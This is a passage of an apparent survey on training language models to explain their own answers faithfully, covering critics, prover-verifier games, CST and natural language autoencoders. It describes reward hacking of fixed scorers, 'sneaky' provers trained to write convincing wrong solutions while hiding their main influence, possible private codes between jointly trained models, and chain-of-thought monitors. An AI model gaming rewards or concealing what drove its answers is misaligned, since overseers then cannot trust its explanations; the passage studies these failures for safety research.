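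An ablation separates these two lessons. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, an ordinary fine-tuned generator wrote the right equation 34.1% of the time. The generator trained with feedback did so 39.8% of the time without a critic at test time and 47.2% with the trained critic. Less than half of the gain therefore comes from better first drafts, and the rest depends on having a critic at test time. With the oracle as the critic, accuracy was 66.0%, but the oracle had three rounds of feedback and the trained critic only one.

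The trained critic's feedback was exactly right on 69.5% of the arithmetic examples, against 63.5% for GPT-3.5, a model several hundred times larger. The critic could also help models that had never trained with it. GPT-3.5 answered 67.1% of SVAMP problems correctly with an ordinary chain of thought, 67.6% with Self-Refine and 70.6% with the REFINER critic. As with the theorem provers, a critic that can locate errors seems to help more than general self-criticism, but it has to be fairly reliable. When Paul and colleagues replaced a quarter of the oracle's comments with random ones at test time, the generator did worse than with the trained critic, because it had learned to follow the feedback it received.

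For the small generators, a program calculates the answer from the equation, so the answer depends entirely on the equation. But this doesn't show why the model chose that equation. If a model adds two numbers because the question contains the word "altogether", a reader can't tell that from the equation, even when it is correct.

The link between intermediate steps and answers is weaker for GPT-3.5, which writes its own answers. In a synthetic logic task, the critic raised the share of correct inference rules from 14.3% to 21.1%, but the share of correct conclusions rose only from 40.6% to 42.1%. Even with the critic, the model reached the right conclusion about twice as often as it stated the right rules. Paul and colleagues suggest that large models may fail to reason from the intermediate steps, or may not use them. If the model didn't use them, the critic improved text that had little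 to do with the answer.

### MaRio and rewards for several qualities

Where REFINER aims at correct steps, MaRio aims at good rationales. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, trained a generator of 0.7 billion parameters that writes a rationale and then an answer. It began by imitating rationales from GPT-3. After that, it learned from four scores:

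- Plausibility is the verdict of VERA, a model that judges whether statements agree with common sense.
- Diversity is high when the rationale doesn't repeat phrases.
- Consistency is P(correct answer | question, rationale) − P(correct answer | question), according to two reference models.
- Task correctness is 1 if the generator's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Only the generator learns from these scores, while the scoring models stay fixed. In each round, the generator writes new rationales, and the system sorts them into bins by score. The system then adds a bin label to the front of each rationale and trains the generator on the labeled text, so the generator learns to associate each label with a level of quality. At test time, the generator receives the labels of the best bins.

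On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, accuracy rose from 57.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 65.1% with MaRio. Plausibility rose from 0.33 to 0.39 and consistency from −0.02 to 0.04. Human raters, who saw the question and the correct answer, preferred MaRio's rationale to the fine-tuned model's on 67% to 83% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

Ramnath and colleagues state that the three qualities of the rationale are "agnostic of the actual prediction made by the LM". The consistency score shows the difference from Hase and colleagues' simulator most clearly. Both compare predictions with and without the explanation, but the simulator predicts the model's answer, while MaRio's reference models predict the correct one. If MaRio's generator answers a question wrongly, the highest consistency score goes to a rationale that supports the correct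 answer rather than the generator's own.

Fixed scorers also allow reward hacking. The researchers tried to reward factual accuracy by asking a larger model whether each rationale was true. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the generator wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." This is true, and the reward did not penalize repetition. When they added a reward for varied wording, the generator began leaving its rationales unfinished. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia but did not mention the heat on Venus.

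### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A critic that keeps learning could close such loopholes as they appear. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large prover writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

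The researchers wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can check them and spot any errors. A solution is checkable by a given verifier if two conditions hold. Completeness means that the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Neural networks can only approximate these conditions.

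Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover learns by reinforcement learning. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write convincing correct solutions, and in the sneaky role convincing incorrect ones.
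3. The new solutions join the verifier's examples, and the next round begins with both models reset to their original weights.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its group. The reward that worked best was

reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role,
reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role,
reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

A generator in the helpful role gets a reward of 1.5 for a correct solution that scores 1.5 above average, and −1.5 for an equally convincing wrong one. It gets −1 for an unconvincing solution, whether right or wrong. This reward therefore puts persuading the verifier ahead of being right. Kirchner and colleagues found that reversing these priorities made training worse. They suspect that the reversed reward led the two roles to drift into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the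 maths.

The researchers also trained a prover on correctness alone to see what the game prevents. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training went on. With the prover-verifier game, they judged helpful solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

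Still, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained on correctness alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The contractors also judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. All these results come from one fairly easy dataset with known answers, and the method can't train on problems whose answers aren't known.

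These results concern checking a solution, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from explaining a model. It defines an explanation as an account of the model's reasoning, whether that reasoning is right or wrong. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, however the model arrived at it. According to the paper, a text can do either without doing the other.

The sneaky prover illustrates the gap. Its solution might turn a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation and then do the algebra correctly. The algebra appears to explain the wrong answer, but the prover went wrong because its prompt assigned it that role. Including this fact in the solution would presumably make it unconvincing, so training rewards the sneaky prover for leaving out the main influence on its answer. The helpful prover has no such influence to hide, but its reward doesn't include a check for hidden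 influences either.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 successor, uses separate models for accuracy and legibility. It trains a solver only for correctness, freezes it, and then trains a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. Kirchner and colleagues had proposed something similar, partly because they worried that optimizing a chain of thought for readers might encourage a model to hide its intentions. The split leaves the solver's own reasoning text untouched, so researchers can still study it. But the translation may not be faithful to that reasoning, because rewarding the translator for checkable solutions gives it an incentive to replace a bad route to a right answer with a better one.

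### A faithfulness critic for driving models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) addresses faithfulness more directly. It is about models that control robots or cars from camera images and write out their reasoning before they act. For example, a driving model might describe a fallen tree in its lane, justify going around it, choose the manoeuvre "change lane" and then output a trajectory for the car to follow.

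The first test compared Alpamayo, an existing driving model, before and after reinforcement learning. In 200 scenes, the training often improved the model's trajectory even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

The researchers then built a critic called Pinocchio. It reads two parts of the planner's output at a time and estimates the probability that they are consistent. It checks five pairs:

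1. the camera image and the description of the scene
2. the description and the justification
3. the justification and the manoeuvre
4. the manoeuvre and the trajectory
5. the justification and the trajectory

Pinocchio is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger Google model. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. On 250 examples that Pinocchio hadn't trained on, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent examples) was 0.87 overall. It scored lowest on the two pairs that involve the scene description (0.81 and 0.78) and highest on the match between justification and manoeuvre (0.94).

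With its training finished, Pinocchio stayed fixed and served as a reward for the planner, which learned through GRPO on about 100,000 driving scenes:

reward = −trajectory error + sum over the five pairs of log(probability of consistency) + reward for correct format.

The planner's penalty is about 0.1 for a pair that Pinocchio rates 90% likely to be consistent, and 2.3 for one it rates 10% likely. One clear mismatch therefore adds more to the penalty than several slightly doubtful pairs. Foutter and colleagues compared the resulting planner with planners trained on other rewards, using about 20,000 scenes from Germany. They counted an output as consistent only if all five of its pairs were.

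| Planner's training | Trajectory error | Consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.117 | 27.7% |
| Trajectory error as reward | 4.169 | 43.4% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning as reward | 4.282 | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio as reward | 4.324 | 61.4% |

The planner trained with Pinocchio as its critic became much more consistent than the one trained on trajectory error alone, but its trajectories were 3.7% less accurate. It was only 3.9 percentage points more consistent than the planner rewarded for resembling expert reasoning. The latter did better on the two pairs involving the scene description, where Pinocchio is weakest, so the planner trained with Pinocchio seems to have picked up the critic's weaknesses. The comparison also somewhat favours Pinocchio, because Gemini scored the outputs by the same procedure that produced Pinocchio's training labels. The planner might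 have learned to produce what Gemini labels consistent, even where Gemini is wrong.

Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A planner could compute its trajectory directly from the image and write a consistent explanation alongside it, which would pass Pinocchio's check. The claim that consistency is necessary also assumes that when one stage of the reasoning causes the next, the two will make sense together. Suppose a planner changes lanes whenever it sees a red car, for no good reason. The text "There is a red car, so I will change lanes" would be faithful, but a critic that judges the argument would probably give it a low score.

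Two other rewards in the study targeted the connection between text and action more directly. One favoured reasoning from which the final trajectory could be predicted, and the other tested the reasoning with counterfactual interventions. The planners trained on them produced consistent outputs only 25.0% and 43.9% of the time, no better than the planner trained on trajectory error alone. Consistency scores don't measure how much the trajectories depend on the text, so these rewards may have failed, or they may have increased that dependence and left the text as muddled as before.

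The study's last experiment does change the input, using Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning and the trajectory both responded appropriately. The Pinocchio-trained planner passed in 7.6% of the scenes, against 4.6% for the latest version of Alpamayo. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three, and every planner failed in the large majority of scenes. This kind of test is good because it shows whether the planner's reasons and actions change together, but the sample is too small to show that the critic helped.

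### Joint, alternating and one-way training

The five systems differ in when the critic learns and in what it knows about the generator's decision.

| System | When the models learn | What the generator's text has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Task model and simulator learn together | The task model's own answer, with a penalty for leakage |
| REFINER | Critic and generator learn separately | The correct intermediate step |
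| MaRio | Only the generator learns, with fixed scorers | Common sense, varied wording and the correct answer |
| Prover-verifier game | Verifier and prover take turns | The assigned role (correct or incorrect) and the verifier's standards |
| Pinocchio | Critic learns first, then stays fixed while the planner learns | The scene, the other parts of the output and the planner's trajectory |

Models that learn together can adapt to each other in ways that don't help anyone else. In Hase and colleagues' game, the task model and simulator both benefit when the simulator guesses right, so they could develop a private code. For example, if the task model began its explanations with "The" for the first option and "A" for the second, the simulator could learn to guess the choice from the first word. Such a code might avoid the leakage penalty, since it is useless without the list of options. The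 results don't show that this happened, and the human-written explanations in training would have made it less likely. But Hase and colleagues warn that joint training may widen the gap between what models and people get from an explanation. The same concern applies to natural language autoencoders, which a later section covers, because they also involve training two models together.

A fixed critic can't develop such a code with the generator, but the generator can exploit its weaknesses throughout training, as the snow leopard example shows. Training the two in turns is a compromise, in which each model trains against a fixed partner and the critic later learns from whatever fooled it. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers solely to deceive the verifiers from each round. After the initial round, none of the three kinds of attack they tried succeeded within 8,000 training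 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round four.

Alternating training can make a critic harder to fool, but it doesn't expand what the critic checks. A perfectly robust verifier would accept all and only the correct solutions, but the prover could still have reached them by different reasoning from what it wrote down.

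### What a critic would have to know about the model

In the stick example, suppose again that the model reacts only to the word "empty-handed" but explains, "Someone who is holding a stick is not empty-handed." The model would earn a high reward for this unfaithful explanation. MaRio's scorers would score it highly because it is plausible and supports the correct answer. A REFINER-style critic would find no faulty step, a verifier would find the argument easy to check, and a Pinocchio-style test would find the sentences, the explanation and the answer consistent with one another.

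The true explanation, "Sentences with 'empty-handed' are usually contradictions", would tend to receive a lower reward, just as a theorem prover would reject it. Over thousands of examples, a model trained on such rewards learns to give good reasons for its answers whether or not it used them. In some cases the training may also lead the model to answer for those reasons, which would make the explanations faithful, but none of these rewards distinguishes between the two outcomes.

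Hase and colleagues' simulator comes closer because it uses the model's actual answer. But it would predict "contradiction" from either explanation, so its verdict is the same for both. To tell the true explanation from the false one, the critic also needs evidence of what the answer depended on.

Changing the input can supply that evidence. Removing the stick from the first sentence makes the two explanations imply different answers, and running the model shows which is right. Counterfactual Simulation Training, covered in the next section, bases its reward on such comparisons.

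## Does rewarding explanations that predict the model's behaviour make them faithful?

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. In the stick example, their method would penalize the explanation "Someone who is holding a stick is not empty-handed" if the model still answered "contradiction" after the stick was removed from the first sentence.

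The reward doesn't depend on whether the model's reasons are good. A model that defers to professors can still earn it if its chain of thought makes the deference predictable.

### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

Counterfactual Simulation Training, or CST, has five steps, of which the last four repeat for up to six rounds:

1. Pair each question with a changed version of it.
2. Have the model answer both versions, with a chain of thought each time.
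3. Have the simulator predict the model's answer to the changed question twice, once from the original answer and its chain of thought and once from the original answer alone.
4. If the chain of thought led to a wrong prediction, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite it until the simulator predicts correctly, with a limit of ten attempts.
5. Train the model towards chains that led to correct predictions and away from those that led to wrong ones.

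Hase and Potts train separate models on two kinds of question pairs. In cue-based pairs, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a Stanford professor's preference for option B or a comment that marks an option as correct, and the changed question omits it. In the other kind, a language model writes a related question, for example which organisms appear last after a forest fire instead of which appear first. Hase and Potts select related questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the right answer, so the simulator can't succeed just by giving its own answer.

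The reward compares the simulator's two predictions:

| Prediction with the chain of thought | Prediction from the answer alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

The size of the reward, |R|, then weights each example in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, it is

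loss = −|R| × log p(good chain and answer) − 0.4 × |R| × log(1 − p(bad chain and answer)),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a text. The first term shrinks as the good chain becomes more probable, and the second shrinks as the bad one becomes less probable.

As a side effect, the reward of 5 encourages the model to follow cues as well as disclose them. A simulator that sees only the answer seldom suspects that a cue swayed the model, so it is usually wrong only when one did. The largest reward therefore goes to answers that follow a cue and disclose it. Hase and Potts found that a value of 5 kept the share of swayed answers roughly constant in large models, but that higher values could increase it.

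For cue-based pairs, the rewriting prompt requires the new chain of thought to state whether the cue changed the model's answer. If it did, the chain must begin with a strong case for the answer the model gives without the cue, then say that the model is changing its answer because of the cue. The rewriter is given the model's answer without the cue, which the model doesn't have when it writes a chain of thought.

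### Large gains on planted cues

With cue-based pairs, Hase and Potts call the simulator a monitor, because it could be used to watch for models that follow improper cues. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of swayed answers for which the monitor correctly predicts a different answer without the cue. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unswayed answers for which it wrongly predicts a change. Monitor G-mean combines them:

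G-mean = √[TPR × (1 − FPR)].

If a cue sways 20 of 100 answers, a monitor that never flags an answer is right 80% of the time, but its recall and G-mean are both zero. Its accuracy would also rise if the cue swayed fewer answers, even if the model's chains of thought were no more informative.

On SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's recall from 12% to 87%. With a final FPR of 3%, that recall gives a G-mean of about 92%. Across SNLI, two sets of ethical questions and one set of legal questions, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 percentage points. Predictions from the answer alone stayed about as accurate as before, so the gain came from the chains of thought.

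In one of the ethical questions, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the prompt ends with the user's opinion that the answer is no. The model answered "no" before and after training. Before training, the model called the act minor in its chain of thought and did not attribute its answer to the user's opinion. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and said that it would answer "yes", then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

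The skill carried over to cues that the model had not met in training, such as an answer from a ouija board. It also carried over to other datasets. Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU and tested it with cues on three datasets that it had not trained on:

| Dataset | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC, school science | 54.7% | 89.8% |
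| ETHICS, everyday moral judgements | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA, medical board exams | 24.7% | 71.8% |

Prompting achieved much less than CST. When Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B-A22B exactly how the simulation test works, its G-mean on MMLU rose by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 with CST. Instructing gpt-oss-120b to put more effort into its reasoning didn't help.

Larger models gained more faithfulness from training, although they did not start out more faithful. On new cues, the G-mean rose from 35% to 61% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. However, the largest model was not clearly better than a 30-billion-parameter one, whose explanations mentioned more real influences but also more false ones.

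CST usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two percentage points. In a further test on science questions that need a lot of reasoning, accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%.

### Small gains on general questions

The results were much weaker when a language model wrote the related questions. For gpt-oss-120b on SNLI, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and some of that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the chain of thought. The advantage of seeing the chain of thought rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 points on ETHICS questions about justice.

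On the other ethical dataset and the legal questions, accuracy improved because the answers became more predictable, not because the chains of thought became more informative. Accuracy fell slightly on MMLU. Hase and Potts suggest that simulation works better on tasks that call for a consistent procedure than on tests of separate facts.

Training succeeded on one SNLI example in which a man with a backpack is looking at white objects on the ground, and the model answers that this doesn't imply he is hiking. Before training, its chain of thought was that he might be on a street, so the simulator predicted a different answer when the man was on a mountain trail, but the model's answer stayed the same. After training, its chain of thought was that he could be standing, which still applies on a trail, and the simulator predicted the answer correctly.

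Another experiment may explain why such successes are rare. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and it ended up guessing which cue to discuss. If it wrote about a comment marking the right answer and the changed question cited a professor, the explanation didn't help the simulator. A model can't disclose everything that might affect its answer, and CST works best when the model can tell which influence the test is about. That is easier with a planted cue than with a related question, which may differ from the original in almost any way.

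### Rewriting compared with reinforcement learning

In a version of CST without rewriting, the model writes several chains of thought per question and learns from those that earn a good reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Hase and Potts compared the two versions on gpt-oss-120b, using MMLU questions with cues and the simulator setup that worked best for reinforcement learning.

| Result | Rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
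|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Final G-mean on new cues | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length, starting from 137 words | 133 words | 187 words |

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally, so it has little to reinforce in a model that rarely discloses a cue. Both approaches used the same reward, but only one made the text much longer, so the improvement didn't require the extra words. Hase and Potts suspect that longer chains already tended to be more faithful and that reinforcement learning amplified this tendency.

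The rewriter succeeded on nearly all chains with planted cues but on at most 70% to 80% of chains for general questions. For the general questions, Hase and Potts therefore combined rewriting with 16 sampled chains per question.

Verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2025, also relies on rewriting. As Hase and Potts describe it, a language model judge looks for answers that were swayed by a cue the chain of thought doesn't mention, and a rewriter adds the acknowledgement. Supervised fine-tuning on the result teaches the model to mention cues that swayed it. CST also trains the model to say when a cue made no difference, and steers it away from misleading chains of thought.

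On MMLU, CST had higher recall and fewer false positives than verbalization fine-tuning, with both familiar and new cues. The comparison somewhat favours CST because the score measures the same kind of prediction that CST rewards.

The clearest failure came with cues against an option, such as a professor saying that the answer is not B. All the questions have two options, so "not B" amounts to "A". Yet when Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on four such cues and tested it on new questions with the same cues, G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues in favour of an option, it rose from 34% to 72%. The model had learned its training examples perfectly, and the cues against an option influenced its answers nearly as much as the cues in favour, so neither poor learning nor weak cues explains the failure. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.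 Whatever the cause, a model that had learned to disclose any influence on its answers should have done better.

### Rewarding a mention only when it is warranted

CST trains reasoning that comes before the answer. Cheah and colleagues trained post-hoc explanations, using a simpler reward and no simulator. After inserting something into a question, they give the model its answer to the altered question and have it explain that answer. A program then searches the explanation for the insertion:

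reward = 1 if the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it,
reward = 1 if it changed nothing and the explanation omits it,
reward = 0 otherwise.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which compared 16 explanations of each answer. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets an average reward of only 0.5. For some models the insertions were random words, such as "secretly", and for others they were opinions, such as "My colleague said the answer is C". The opinions always favoured a wrong option.

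The table shows Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention. The familiar datasets are e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about social situations. The models had not trained on the test questions from either dataset. The new datasets are ComVE and StrategyQA.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
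|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training clearly worked on the familiar datasets, but what the models learned about random words was almost useless on new datasets. Only Qwen's training on opinions carried over fully.

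In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For Qwen, the correlation between these judgements and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 with random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 with opinions. (The paper's text gives 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions in both experiments, but its tables list those values only for reinforcement learning. Llama's supervised results in the tables also look unreliable, because two conditions appear to have changed places.)

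The fine-tuned models still failed to mention the influences when they explained their answers, and they often wrote that the inserted word did not affect the decision. Detecting an influence and disclosing it are therefore separate skills, so a critic that teaches a model to recognize its influences may leave its explanations unchanged.

### What the mention reward overlooks

Reinforcement learning made the explanations shorter, especially those that did not mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues call this a risk-averse strategy because a shorter explanation is less likely to contain a needless mention, but they caution that it may also leave out context readers need. The trained models did not copy more of the prompt when they correctly mentioned an insertion, which rules out the simplest form of reward hacking.

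But a mention can earn the reward without explaining why the model chose its answer. In one example, a cyclist is riding down a road and the model is asked whether he is fixing his bike. Qwen answered "no", but switched to option C, "maybe", when the prompt added that a colleague favoured C. After training on opinions, its explanation argued that the description doesn't settle the matter and ended, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This counts as a mention, but a reader learns only that the colleague and the model agree, not that the model changed its answer because of the colleague.

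In another example, Llama had to choose what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will do next. Inserting "tutorially" into option B made Llama switch from B to A, "needed to make sure the directions were accurate". After training, its explanation was that Remy would give directions quickly, without making sure they were accurate or organizing them "tutorially". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer but gets full marks because it contains the inserted word.

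The program can also fail to reward a good explanation. When the word "educated" changed Qwen's answer about whether a scene contained several people, the trained model explained that the scene gave no information about anyone's education. This is a sensible reason for the change, but the explanation got no reward because it didn't contain "educated".

Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels once, before training. Training can also shift the model's answers, so an insertion that changed the original model's answer may no longer change the trained model's. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answers drifting towards the old labels. They did not measure this drift, and they propose recomputing the labels during training as a next step. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its final test uses the original model's decisions or the trained model's. If it uses the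 original model's, the scores don't show that the explanations are faithful to the model that wrote them.

### Training on constructed explanations

Supervised fine-tuning can teach disclosure directly if its examples already contain likely causes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed such examples for Tulu-2, a pair of instruction-following models based on Llama 2. They blacked out each word of an input in turn and calculated

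influence of a word = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without the word).

The models then trained on explanations built from the most influential word. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it copies the input with the word blacked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word to get a different answer. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, it might name "hate", black it out, or change it to "love".

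An explanation passes the test if removing or replacing its chosen word changes the model's answer. These are the pass rates for the 13-billion-parameter model before and after training:

| Style | Sentiment of posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
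| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine rates rose. Training the same model on correct labels without explanations mostly lowered the rates or left them about the same, so the gains come from the constructed explanations. The percentages are low partly because the test blacks out one word, which often leaves the answer unchanged. On sentiment, even the constructed attributions passed only 30.4% of the time, close to the trained model's 25.5%.

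The gains generalized reliably only in the attribution style, in which the model names influential words. After training on sentiment, the model improved at this by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news headlines, whereas the redaction and counterfactual styles generalized poorly to new tasks. Attribution was also the only style that improved consistently when the model could use several words instead of one. On sentiment, attribution training also improved the model's explanations in the other two styles, although they require it to edit a sentence rather than list a word.

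Doi and colleagues consider whether the models had just learned a trick for passing the test. They note that a model trained on sentiment named words such as "hate" and "not" for that task, but "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics, so it had evidently not memorized a list of words. But a person who had never seen the model would also guess that "Google" matters for a headline's topic. Comparing the words the trained model names with another model's guesses would show how much of the improvement reflects knowledge of itself rather than knowledge of which words usually matter.

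### Does the model report its reasons or apply a rule?

A similar doubt applies to the training on opinions. The opinions there always favour a wrong option, and the model has its answer available when it writes the explanation. It could simply mention the colleague whenever its answer matches the colleague's suggestion. Suppose 90% of the influential opinions move the answer to the suggested option, and 10% of the remaining answers match the suggestion anyway. This rule would then have a Phi-CCT of 0.8, higher than either trained model's score, although following it requires no insight into why the model answered as it did.

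Such a rule would work on new datasets, as Qwen's training did, but it wouldn't help with random words, which don't suggest an answer. Training on opinions left Qwen's score with random words almost unchanged (0.210 before, 0.208 after). The rule explains Llama's results less well. Llama's training on opinions carried over poorly to new datasets but raised its score with random words from 0.048 to 0.178. Cheah and colleagues report this transfer as going the other way, from random words to opinions, and take it as a sign that Llama learned an abstract link between influence and disclosure. According to their tables, transfer in that direction was negligible (from 0.038 to 0.057). The transfer from opinions to random words still hints at something general, since practice with colleagues' opinions doesn't teach a model to name stray adverbs. But it is small, and in the example about Remy, the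 model trained on opinions mentioned "tutorially" only while listing options it claimed to reject.

The matching rule, under which a model claims to be influenced whenever its answer matches the cue, would also do fairly well on CST's test. About 80% of CST's cues point to a wrong option, and the training cues change about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU. If the model is right 90% of the time without a cue, then out of 100 answers, 26 would agree with the cue anyway, 35 would switch to it and 39 would resist it. A model following the rule would disclose all 35 real influences and falsely claim influence on 26 of the other 65 answers, for a recall of 100%, an FPR of 40% and a G-mean of about 77%. This is only slightly below the trained models' G-means of around 80% on MMLU, so those results alone don't show that the models can tell when a cue has swayed them.

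The SNLI result is stronger evidence, because with an FPR of 3%, the model must usually distinguish answers that a cue changed from answers it would have given anyway. The examples suggest that it does this by first solving the problem without the cue, which lets it detect whether the cue will change its answer. In a legal question about a man who sets fire to a restaurant's waste paper, Qwen3-235B-A22B first works out that the answer is A, then states that Professor Sapolsky favours B and changes its answer to match his.

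This makes the influence visible, which is what a monitor needs. But it may not describe how the model decided before training. The model's earlier chain of thought on the same question built a legal argument for B, so the professor's opinion may have worked by making that argument seem more convincing. The new text describes a model that knows the better answer and overrides it. Both accounts predict that the model will answer A without the cue, so the reward doesn't favour either one. The new account might be true of the trained model if training has taught it to decide this way. Truncating the chain of thought before it mentions the professor, as in the test by Lanham and colleagues, would help show whether the final answer depends on that step.

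Other transfer results suggest that the models learned more than a set phrase but less than a general ability to report their reasons. CST's effects carried over to unfamiliar cues and subjects, but not between planted cues and general questions, and CST hardly worked for cues against an option. Hase and Potts conclude that training for faithfulness may need widely varied data.

Training can even make explanations more misleading on less artificial tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on cases held out from training. Five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript of each model's behaviour and predicted what it would do in altered versions of the case. The untrained models' explanations didn't improve these predictions. The trained models' explanations helped the weak simulators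 but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would have changed the behaviour were often wrong.

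## Can two models trained together describe what another model is computing?

The training methods in the last two sections reward a text for its quality or for matching the model's answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is instead rewarded for how well its text captures the numbers inside the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer that describes part of a third model's internal state in English and a reconstructor that tries to recover that state from the description alone. The two are trained together, with the verbalizer as the generator and the reconstructor as its critic.

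### How an NLA turns numbers into text and back

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which later layers use to predict what comes next. An activation can carry information that the model hasn't written down. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 starts a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "grab it", its activation at the end of that line may already contain a plan to rhyme with "rabbit".

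An NLA reads one activation at a time, from one token and one layer. Training repeats five steps:

1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, reads a text, and the researchers record an activation h.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation: z = verbalizer(h).
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces its own list of numbers: ĥ = reconstructor(z).
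4. The verbalizer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so it is higher the closer the two lists are.
5. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning to write explanations that earn more reward. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to turn those same explanations into the right activations.

Both models start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. Training updates both models on every batch, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point.

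The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, FVE is 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

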